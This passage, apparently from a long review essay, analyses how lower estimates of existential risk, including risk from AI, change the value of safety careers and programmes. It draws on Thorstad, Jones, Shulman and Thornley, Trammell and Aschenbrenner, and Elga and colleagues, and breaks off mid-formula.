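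An estimate may fall because the danger was never as large as people thought, which is one reason Ord's estimate of climate risk fell. In that case, the table's fixed-fraction column applies as it stands. The same 1,000 careers have gone into the field and each doubling still removes 7% of the risk, but there is a tenth as much risk to remove, so one more career prevents 8,000 expected deaths instead of 80,000.

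If earlier work brought the risk down, the field also has more people and fewer easy gains left. Aviation is an extreme example. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that a pilot who skips some training will probably cope even if the emergency he didn't prepare for happens. Engineers have built so many safeguards into flying that no single one makes much difference. For similar reasons, buildings collapse perhaps once per million years of use, or less often.

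But success is also evidence that the work is effective. Suppose that the field grew from 1,000 careers of effort to 4,000 while the risk fell from 10% to 1%. If each doubling of effort removed 7% of the remaining risk, that growth would have lowered the risk only to about 8.6%. If the work caused the whole fall, each doubling removed about 68%. If the next doubling did as well, one more career would prevent 33,000 expected deaths. If the easy gains are gone and the next doubling removes only 7%, one more career would prevent 2,000. Somebody deciding whether to join the field would learn more from asking its members what they would do next than from refining the 1% estimate.

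The estimate may also fall because the problem turns out to be easier, and then the value of further work can rise. Suppose a field has spent 1,000 person-years on the unsolved problem from the last section and will spend another 1,000 before the danger arrives. With an upper limit of 100,000 person-years, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives an 85% chance that the field fails. Then someone discovers an approach that is certain to work within 10,000. The chance of failure drops to 70%, but the chance that one extra person-year makes the difference doubles, from about 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 4,600. If the field was already going to spend 10,000 person-years, however, it would now be certain to succeed in time, and an extra person-year would be worth nothing.

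It can be hard to tell how difficult a problem is from a few results. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. If she makes no progress, either the approach is bad or the problem is hard, and she should respond differently in each case. Early success is also ambiguous, because she may have found a good approach to a problem that remains hard for everyone else.

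### Whether a precise estimate matters

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post by harsimony, argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other such risks each seem less likely than that. On this view, someone whose estimate falls from 99% to 1% should keep the same priorities. She should also keep the same projects, since in either case people probably need to try as many things as possible, and quickly.

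Carl Shulman, who works on prioritisation, replied in the comments that his experience was the opposite. He would rather have reliable, widely believed estimates than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. He said funders need the estimates to set budgets and to decide how good a project must be to support, and that the estimates can determine whether an intervention does good or harm. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought that strong evidence that AI is very hard to align would favour persuading countries and companies to coordinate, while strong evidence that it is easy would favour helping the more responsible developers to move faster.

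harsimony answered that what matters is how far people can change the risk, and that going from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would multiply the expected value of the future by ten in either case. The arithmetic is wrong for one of them. Going from 99% to 90% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, which is tenfold, but going from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. Both changes do add nine percentage points, so they save the same number of expected lives. That supports harsimony's conclusion only if the same work could bring about either change.

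Only the fixed-points model supports the claim that the level of risk doesn't matter between 1% and 99%. If work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, it is 99 times as valuable at 99% as at 1%. Under the log-odds model, its value is the same at 1% and 99% but 25 times as high at 50%. A funder with unlimited money could ignore these differences and support every useful project that does no harm. A funder with limited money might have a better use for it unless a career prevents at least 20,000 expected deaths. That funder would pay for the career in the table at 10% risk but, under two of the three models, refuse at 1%.

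The claim about ranking is also doubtful. Ord put the risk from pandemics at 1 in 30, well above 1%, and another commenter pointed out that the largest risk may not be the one where extra work does the most good. harsimony accepted that point and agreed it was more accurate to say that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" doesn't matter. This concedes most of what was in dispute, because 1% and 99% differ by about two orders of magnitude.

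Shulman's point about good and harm is right, but he gave no figures. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* argues that without thresholds it is hard to see which decisions would change. Suppose, as an invented example, that delaying a technology by a year would remove a tenth of the risk of a fatal accident but add half a percentage point to the risk that a reckless rival develops it first. If the accident risk is 20%, the delay removes two points and adds half a point, so it helps. If the accident risk is 2%, the delay removes a fifth of a point and adds half a point, so it does harm. The two effects cancel out at an accident risk of 5%. Someone whose estimate falls from 20% to 10% can therefore keep supporting the delay, but someone whose estimate falls from 6% to 4% should start opposing it.

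The make-up of an estimate can matter as much as its level. A person who says 50% may think that the risk really is close to 50%, or she may think it equally likely that the problem is easy, with a 2% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 98% risk. If work shifts the log-odds, it is worth about 13 times more in the first case, because in the second it does little good whether the problem is easy or nearly hopeless. The forum question mentions a model by a writer called Froolow, who similarly concluded that funders should prepare separate plans for a high-risk and a low-risk world instead of one plan for a middling risk.

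### One person's chance of making the difference

Most of the argument so far applies to an individual as well as to a field, but the probabilities are far smaller for the individual. This leads some people to dismiss work on AI safety as a "Pascal's mugging". *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on an effective altruism forum, describes this as a case in which very high stakes come with a very small probability. A common reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not small.

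That reply uses the wrong probability. Thornley (2026) shows this with a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to ensure that the result is heaven in exchange for a passerby's wallet. The passerby's decision should depend on the probability that handing over the wallet changes the result, which is almost zero even though the chance of hell is 50%.

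One reader of the post replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what governments or societies should do, and that a society could clearly lower the risk a good deal. Thornley accepted this, but had more often heard a high p(doom) cited to individuals worried about their own choices. For them, the argument also has to show that one person has a high enough chance of lowering the risk. Thornley thinks the chance is high enough, since almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because a short chain of acquaintances makes it possible to pass on a message but gives little reason to think the message would change anything.

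Another reader argues more convincingly that small chances are less suspicious when many people's contributions add up to a large one. In the table's example, one career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe when the risk is 10%. Even with diminishing returns, a thousand more careers would lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points and prevent 56 million expected deaths. It would be odd to consider the thousand careers worthwhile together but each one foolish. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin (2012) similarly compares work on existential risk to voting and campaigning, which people accept as reasonable although one person rarely decides an election.

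People also differ in how much they can contribute. *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* includes an estimate that assumes a tenth of the workforce accounts for 90% of the effect. Under that assumption, a person at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms and one at the 90th averts 269. These figures follow from the assumed inequality, not from measurement, but if they are even roughly right, a newcomer's impact depends more on which of these people she resembles than on whether the risk is 10% or 1%.

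She should also subtract the chance that her work makes things worse. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* worried that safety research could give decision-makers a false sense of security, and cited a suggestion that early warnings about AI had helped create the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. A career with a 10 in a million chance of averting catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one is clearly worth having. If the risk falls to 1%, the chance of averting catastrophe may fall to 1 in a million while the chance of causing one stays at 2 in a million, and the career could then do more harm than good.

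## Accounting for other risks and for later centuries

A doctor who cures a patient's pneumonia gives her decades of life if she is otherwise healthy, but only months if she also has late-stage cancer. Preventing an existential catastrophe is likewise worth more if humanity then survives for a long time. The calculations so far counted only the eight billion people alive today. If future generations also count, the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on the other dangers they will face, so a lower estimate of those dangers can raise the estimated value of prevention.

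### A constant risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the simplest model of this to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

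v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 49 if it is 2%.

Now someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which add up to v ÷ r. Multiplying the two gives:

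gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Reducing the risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. The same fraction removes more risk when the risk is high, but there is then less future to save.

Removing one percentage point of risk gains 0.01 × v ÷ r. That is 0.05v, or five years of human life, when the risk is 20%, and 0.5v, or fifty years, when it is 2%. If work removes a fixed number of percentage points, lowering the risk estimate from 20% to 2% therefore makes that work ten times as valuable.

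In these formulas, r is both the risk this century and the risk in every later century. If the risk is instead r this century and q in each later one, surviving this century is worth v ÷ q. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains f × v × r ÷ q, and removing one percentage point gains 0.01 × v ÷ q, whatever the risk is now.

| Risk in each later century (q) | Gain from removing a tenth of a 20% risk now | Gain from removing a tenth of a 2% risk now | Gain from removing one point now |
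|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.01v | 0.05v |
| 2% | 1v | 0.1v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 2v | 10v |

In every row, a lower risk this century makes removing a tenth of it less valuable. The gain stays at 0.1v only if the later risk also falls from 20% to 2%. A person who has lowered her estimate should therefore check whether her evidence also applies to later centuries. A proof that some physical process cannot destroy the Earth applies to all of them. But if she has only learned that a dangerous technology will arrive in 2150 instead of 2050, the risk has moved from this century to the next. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth less, both because there is less risk to remove and because the higher risk next century lowers the expected value of surviving this one.

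### Thorstad's argument

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. If the second century from now is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × v ÷ r. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is f × v × (2 − r) ÷ r². Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* also includes cubic growth, which might happen if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is the same in every century.

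| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v |

Faster growth puts more of the value in distant centuries, which humanity will probably not reach if the risk is high. The chance of surviving fifty centuries is 36% at a risk of 2% per century and about 1 in 70,000 at 20%.

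The pattern also holds for work with lasting effects. With no growth in value, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century would add about 0.56v at a risk of 20% per century and 5.6v at 2%.

Thorstad concludes that two popular beliefs are in tension: that existential risk is very high, perhaps 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond that of relieving poverty or disease. People usually cite the first belief in support of the second, but if the risk stays high, it limits how much future there is to save. Even if he is right, the work may still be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. His argument hardly affects the estimates of expected deaths in the previous section, which counted only those people.

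### Whether the danger will pass

Someone can hold both beliefs if she expects the danger to be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and then either learns to control that power or dies out. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

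If the risk is r for N centuries and q afterwards, Thorstad shows that removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q) ÷ q

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which is at most f × v. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. When N is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one, f × v × r ÷ q.

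The gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. The next table again shows this gain, assuming that the risk falls to 0.1% per century when the period ends.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 20% per century until then | Risk of 2% per century until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 2v |
| 2 centuries | 16v | 2v |
| 5 centuries | 8.3v | 1.9v |
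| 10 centuries | 2.8v | 1.7v |
| 20 centuries | 0.4v | 1.4v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.8v |

If the danger passes within a century or two, lowering the risk estimate from 20% to 2% cuts the value of prevention by a factor of eight to ten. If the danger lasts 13 centuries or more, the same change makes prevention more valuable. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

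Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and technology will probably become even more powerful. He considers three reasons why the risk might fall anyway.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks it could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by as much as the hypothesis requires. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, it would be protecting twenty times as many people, which might make it care twenty times as much about existential risk. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

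Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all natural risks over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all risks combined. An engineered disease could travel to Mars on the same ships as the settlers. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are probably millennia away.

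The third reason is economic. As societies grow richer, they may spend more on safety, just as some countries polluted more while they industrialised and cleaned up once they could afford it. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objected that Leopold Aschenbrenner's early version treated consumption as the source of danger, when most people who fear extinction worry about technology. He also objected that Aschenbrenner assumed societies would spend the right amount on safety, although every country would prefer others to pay.

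### An economic case for falling risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a new version in which better technology directly raises the risk (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2024). A society with technology level A could consume A, but it consumes only a share x and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant multiplied by Aᵅ × xᵝ, where the positive numbers α and β describe how strongly technology and the share consumed affect the risk.

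A planner chooses x each year to best balance consumption and survival. While the society is poor, extra consumption does a lot of good, so the planner gives up none of it and the risk rises with technology. Once the society is rich, extra consumption adds little and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner gives up some consumption for safety and the risk eventually falls.

The yearly risk of catastrophe doesn't always fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. The yearly risks must add up to a finite total, and they do so only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, permanent survival is possible. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that each doubling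 does add less.

In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. They chose the settings to produce today's level and the date of the peak, so neither is a prediction. In the long run, the simulated risk falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism, and it does address his complaint about consumption. Its result also holds even if the planner heavily discounts the future. But no planner sets safety policy for the whole world. The model also requires β to be larger than α, which means that a society can always lower the risk by holding consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety. Thorstad gives asteroid deflection as an example of safety spending that might backfire. The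 technology could save the Earth, but people could also use it for mining or war, and Ord thinks this makes developing it a bad idea.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that the risk might fall because advanced AI manages the other dangers, saying the question is too large for his paper. This omission is serious because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and many people who expect a short time of perils expect AI to end it, either by managing the other dangers or by causing a catastrophe.

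The hypothesis can also matter even if it is unlikely. Someone might give it a 10% chance, with the risk falling to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise expect a constant risk. If her estimate of the present risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it gains 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 20v, or about 2.1v, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the danger passes. If her estimate falls to 2%, the gain drops to about 0.3v. The constant-risk result, in which the size of the present risk makes no difference to the gain, is therefore a poor guide for anyone who isn't nearly certain that the danger will last.

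### Changing risk and changing value

Muñoz Morán extends the same model in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He counts in years instead of centuries and lets the risk and the value of each year change over time. He also varies what he calls persistence, the number of years for which a piece of work keeps the risk down. A law might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might last thousands.

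His worked example assumes that the risk is about 0.22% a year for the next hundred years, or 20% over the century, and then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. An action that halves the risk for five years gains the equivalent of 28.6 years of the world as it is now. If the risk this century were 2% instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, the same action would gain about 3.2 years.

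The report then compares 20 scenarios, combining four paths for risk with five for value. The most useful comparison is for an action that removes a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If risk and value both stay constant, the action gains the equivalent of about four hours of the present world. With a time of perils and constant value, it gains three days. With a time of perils and value that grows in proportion to time, it gains eleven months. The gain rises to 182 years if value grows with the square of time, and to 54,600 years if it grows with the cube. Under constant risk, the gain is only four months even if value grows with the cube of time.

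Nobody knows how the value of the future will grow, and the assumption about growth changes the result by a factor of about six million, far more than the tenfold difference between estimates of 20% and 2%. Muñoz Morán warns against relying on any single figure.

He also tests what happens if humanity faces a second dangerous period after the first. This reduces the value of the five-year action by only about a fifth. An action whose effects last 2,000 years becomes more valuable, because it reduces the risk in both periods. He doubts that many actions have effects lasting more than 50 years, since governments reverse policies and somebody else might have done the same work a little later.

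The "safe" period in his worked example is still quite dangerous. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If a civilisation could become safer than that, we should expect a time of perils to make prevention much more valuable than his figures suggest.

### Several risks at once

So far, r has covered all dangers combined, but most people work on only one of them. Preventing a pandemic does less for future generations if a war later kills everyone.

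Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to an earlier estimate of the value of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of biological extinction, and assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years with ten billion people alive at a time. Thorstad adds the other risks. If b is the biological risk per century, r is the total risk per century, and the programme works only in this century, it saves an expected 10¹² × 0.01 × b ÷ r years of life. (Ten billion people living for a century make 10¹² years.)

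With a biological risk of 0.5% and a total risk of 20%, the programme costs $1,000 for each year of life it saves. With the same programme and biological risk but a total risk of 2%, it costs $100 per year of life. Thorstad uses $100 as a rough benchmark for the best global health charities, so lower estimates of the other risks could make biosecurity competitive with them. This calculation again assumes that the total risk never falls.

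Other risks matter even within a single century. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* illustrates this with a 90% risk from AI, a 10% risk from biology and a 1% risk from asteroids. The chance of surviving all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 8.9%. Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point raises this to 9.8%, while the same reduction in biological risk raises it only to 9.0%. The AI reduction increases the chance of survival nine times as much because AI is the risk we are least likely to survive.

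### How people divide money between risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget in such cases and tested whether people do it well. They define a risk's *addressability* as how much a given sum raises the chance of surviving it. The risk's *complacency* is the present chance of survival divided by the addressability, and the money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency.

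In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. The same money could raise the first chance to 9% or the second to 80%. Spending it on the first danger is better, even though that adds only 5 points instead of 40. It makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), compared with 3.2% (4% × 80%) if the money goes to the second. Complacency, the current chance of survival divided by the gain, is 0.8 (4 ÷ 5) for the first danger and 1 (40 ÷ 40) for the second.

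Spending on a risk raises the chance of surviving it, and so raises its complacency. Once its complacency equals that of the next risk, the best plan is to split further money so that the two stay equal. Suppose the chance of surviving one risk is 30% and the chance of surviving another is 45%, and $100 million could raise either chance by 30 percentage points. The best split is $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second, which brings both chances to 52.5%.

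In the experiments, American adults recruited online imagined running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Their task was to divide $100 million among three independent dangers to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Each person saw six of the 120 versions of the problem. The analysis covers the 2,072 people who finished and passed an attention check, across three ways of presenting the problem.

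People spread the money too evenly. On a measure where 1.10 is an equal three-way split, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They mostly noticed where money would have the largest effect, but gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the choices to measure how much weight people gave each factor. People gave addressability about 80% of the weight they should have, and the chance of survival only about 27%.

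Changing the presentation didn't help. The first version described how far money would reduce the chance of each disaster. A second described how far it would raise the chance of avoiding each one. A third also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which left participants with little arithmetic to do. The average allocations hardly changed, and 59% of people failed the attention check in the third version, compared with about 34% in the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how far it would reduce the total risk. They have not tested this, though it sounds sensible.

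The participants were not policymakers, and each extra dollar in the experiment did as much good as the last, which is rarely true in practice. The mistake also matters less when the risks are small. The chances of survival in the experiment varied widely, with some as low as 1%. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99.9% chance of surviving nuclear war, so removing a small amount of AI risk is worth only about 11% more than removing the same amount of nuclear risk. At those levels, a donor can safely focus mostly on where money has the largest effect, but someone who puts the risk from AI at 90% can't.

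### When one risk falls

Under the product rule, work on one risk also becomes more valuable when the estimate for another risk falls. If the risk from AI is 20%, a project that lowers pandemic risk by a small amount d raises the total chance of survival by 0.8 × d. If the AI risk falls to 2%, the same project raises it by 0.98 × d. The project is then 22.5% more valuable, because the people it saves are less likely to be killed by AI.

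The increase is larger if the good news about AI also applies to every later century. With a constant pandemic risk of 1%, the total risk per century falls from 20.8% to just under 3%, so surviving this century is worth about seven times as much. Combined with the 22.5% increase, this makes pandemic work about eight and a half times as valuable.

The value of AI work changes differently. If the work removes a fixed fraction of the AI risk and the good news applies only to this century, its value drops tenfold. A donor who had thought AI and pandemic projects equally good should now think the pandemic project is about twelve times better. Most of that change comes from the fall in the value of AI work, and the pandemic project itself isn't much better than before. If the AI work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, its value doesn't fall at all, and the pandemic project is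 only 22.5% better.

These figures treat the risks as independent. A commenter on *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* pointed out that some uncertainties affect several risks at once, such as whether people could rebuild after civilisation collapsed. Someone who learns that recovery is easier than she thought might lower her estimates for both pandemics and nuclear war. If both fell from 20% to 2% for this century, work that removes a fixed fraction of the pandemic risk would be worth about an eighth as much, instead of a tenth, because the fall in nuclear risk offsets a little of the loss.

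## Deciding how much to spend and when the risk is low enough to stop

A government that knows how much good a safety programme would do still has to decide whether to pay for it. Money spent on preventing extinction can't also be spent on hospitals or left for people to spend themselves, so at some point another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Economists look for that point by comparing the value of safety with the value of consumption. Regulators more often set a limit on the risk people can be exposed to.

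### Consumption or safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a typical American who divides her income between consumption and spending to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. She faces this risk once, after about ten years, and if she survives, she consumes all her income from then on. She cares about her own life and gives no weight to future generations.

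She should move money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here u′(c) is the well-being she would get from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is how far one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk. V is the value of the life she keeps if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Jones rearranges this into a condition for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

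s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The formula counts the value of life in years of consumption. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. For the risk, Jones takes 1%. For effectiveness he guesses at least 0.01, which means that a 1% rise in spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying the three gives:

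0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

That is about $550 billion a year for the United States. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but by March he had weakened this to "could be optimal".

If effectiveness stayed at 0.01 at every level of spending, the best budget would be almost proportional to the risk. If the risk estimate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the best budget would fall from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%.

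### How the best budget changes with the estimate

Jones's fuller model lets the returns to spending run out. It gives the risk after spending x as:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and spending can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones writes in slides from August 2025. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%.

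Safety is very expensive on these assumptions, but the best plan is still to spend 15.8% of GDP on it every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The 15.8% budget is far above 1.8% mainly because effectiveness at that point is 0.275 instead of 0.01. If the risk is 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP. Jones gives the budgets for risks of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and the table's other rows come from solving his equation for other risks.

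| Risk over ten years with no spending | Best budget, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46.2% |
| 10% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.2% or less | Nothing |

If the estimate falls from 20% to 2%, the best budget only halves, but a further fall to 0.2% reduces it to zero. At 20%, the best budget already removes 96% of the risk that money can remove, so spending more would achieve little. At 2%, the halved budget still removes 80%.

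The first column is the risk without further work, so a forecast that already counts on a large safety effort doesn't belong there.

Jones thinks the size of these budgets should be less surprising after Covid-19. The United States accepted a drop of nearly 4% in GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He concedes there is little sign that 4% was the right amount, but the response does show that a rich country can bear a cost of that size for a short time.

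### The risk at which spending reaches zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. In Jones's model this happens when the risk is below:

1 ÷ (α × φ × βV)

On the baseline figures, α is 6.93 and φ is 0.5. A 40-year-old who survives the danger will be 50 by then and have about 30 years left instead of 40, so her life is worth 135 years of consumption, or about 122 after discounting. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24%. (Jones's own rounded version of the condition gives 0.33%.)

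Nobody knows how effective the spending is, which makes this threshold hard to use as a stopping rule. The next table varies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove and keeps everything else at the baseline.

| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | Risk below which the best budget is zero |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.73% |
| 50% (baseline) | 0.24% |
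| 80% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.04% |

Nobody has measured that share, and Jones considers values from 0% to 99%. A person whose estimate falls from 2% to 0.5% should therefore keep spending if she thinks safety work is moderately effective and stop if she thinks it is only weakly effective.

The threshold also depends on the value assigned to a life. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans reports that Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on asteroid impacts. Using that figure instead of $10 million raises the baseline threshold from 0.24% to about 3.2%. But spending on asteroids may be low only because governments neglect rare disasters, in which case it is a poor guide to how much people value their lives.

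The conclusion that spending should be exactly zero below 0.24% is also doubtful, because it depends on the shape of Jones's curve, in which the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the next. If returns are closer to logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt argues, the first projects in a neglected field are much more effective than later ones, and some would be worth funding well below 0.24%. The threshold makes more sense as the point below which a programme costing a percent or more of GDP is no longer worthwhile.

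Jones tried to account for his uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with random settings. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending can remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best budget was zero in only 13% of the runs. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so the 33% result doesn't mean there is a 33% chance that spending is pointless.

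Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the right amount but that it was far more than current spending. In his slides, he suggests about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as an amount that is easy to justify. That figure is easier to defend than 15.8% because it allows for effectiveness to be much lower than he assumes.

### Pricing a list of programmes

Jones treats mitigation as an abstract good that people buy by the dollar. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley instead estimate the cost of specific measures the US government could take over ten years, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear inspections and AI safety research. They put the total below $400 billion.

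They estimate the risk from Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics over the next hundred years and his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance per century, or about 1.85% per decade, of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. They judge that the programmes would lower this decade's chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A disaster of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so the programmes would save an expected 181,500 of the 330 million people in the United States. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive,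 so the programmes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored.

The estimate that the programmes would reduce risk by 0.1 points is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar, and their own best guess is 0.5 points. But even 0.1 points is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, where $400 billion would lower a 1% risk by less than 0.005 points. The programmes address several dangers and Jones considers only AI, but that can't explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

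A lower risk estimate would weaken their case, but how much depends on the other assumptions. If the programmes remove a fixed fraction of the risk, the cautious version of the calculation breaks even when the risk is about 1.15% per decade. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, it breaks even at about 0.09%. Someone who lowered her estimate from 1.85% to 0.5% would reject the programmes under the first set of assumptions but still find them excellent value under the second.

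However, about $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for biological threats, and they also justify that part without mentioning extinction. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the annual cost of the biological programmes. So someone who decides that pandemics can't kill everyone still has a good reason to fund the programmes.

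Cost-benefit analysis also sets a limit on spending. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worth funding if several countries shared the cost. An argument based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future sets no such limit in practice, because it can justify heavy sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject a government that demanded those sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk almost as much as one based on that argument, and that voters could support it.

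### Accepting a risk in exchange for growth

A society can also avoid a technological risk by not building the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept in order to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it goes well, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The planner should accept any risk below:

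1 − (value of the future without the AI ÷ value of the future if it goes well)

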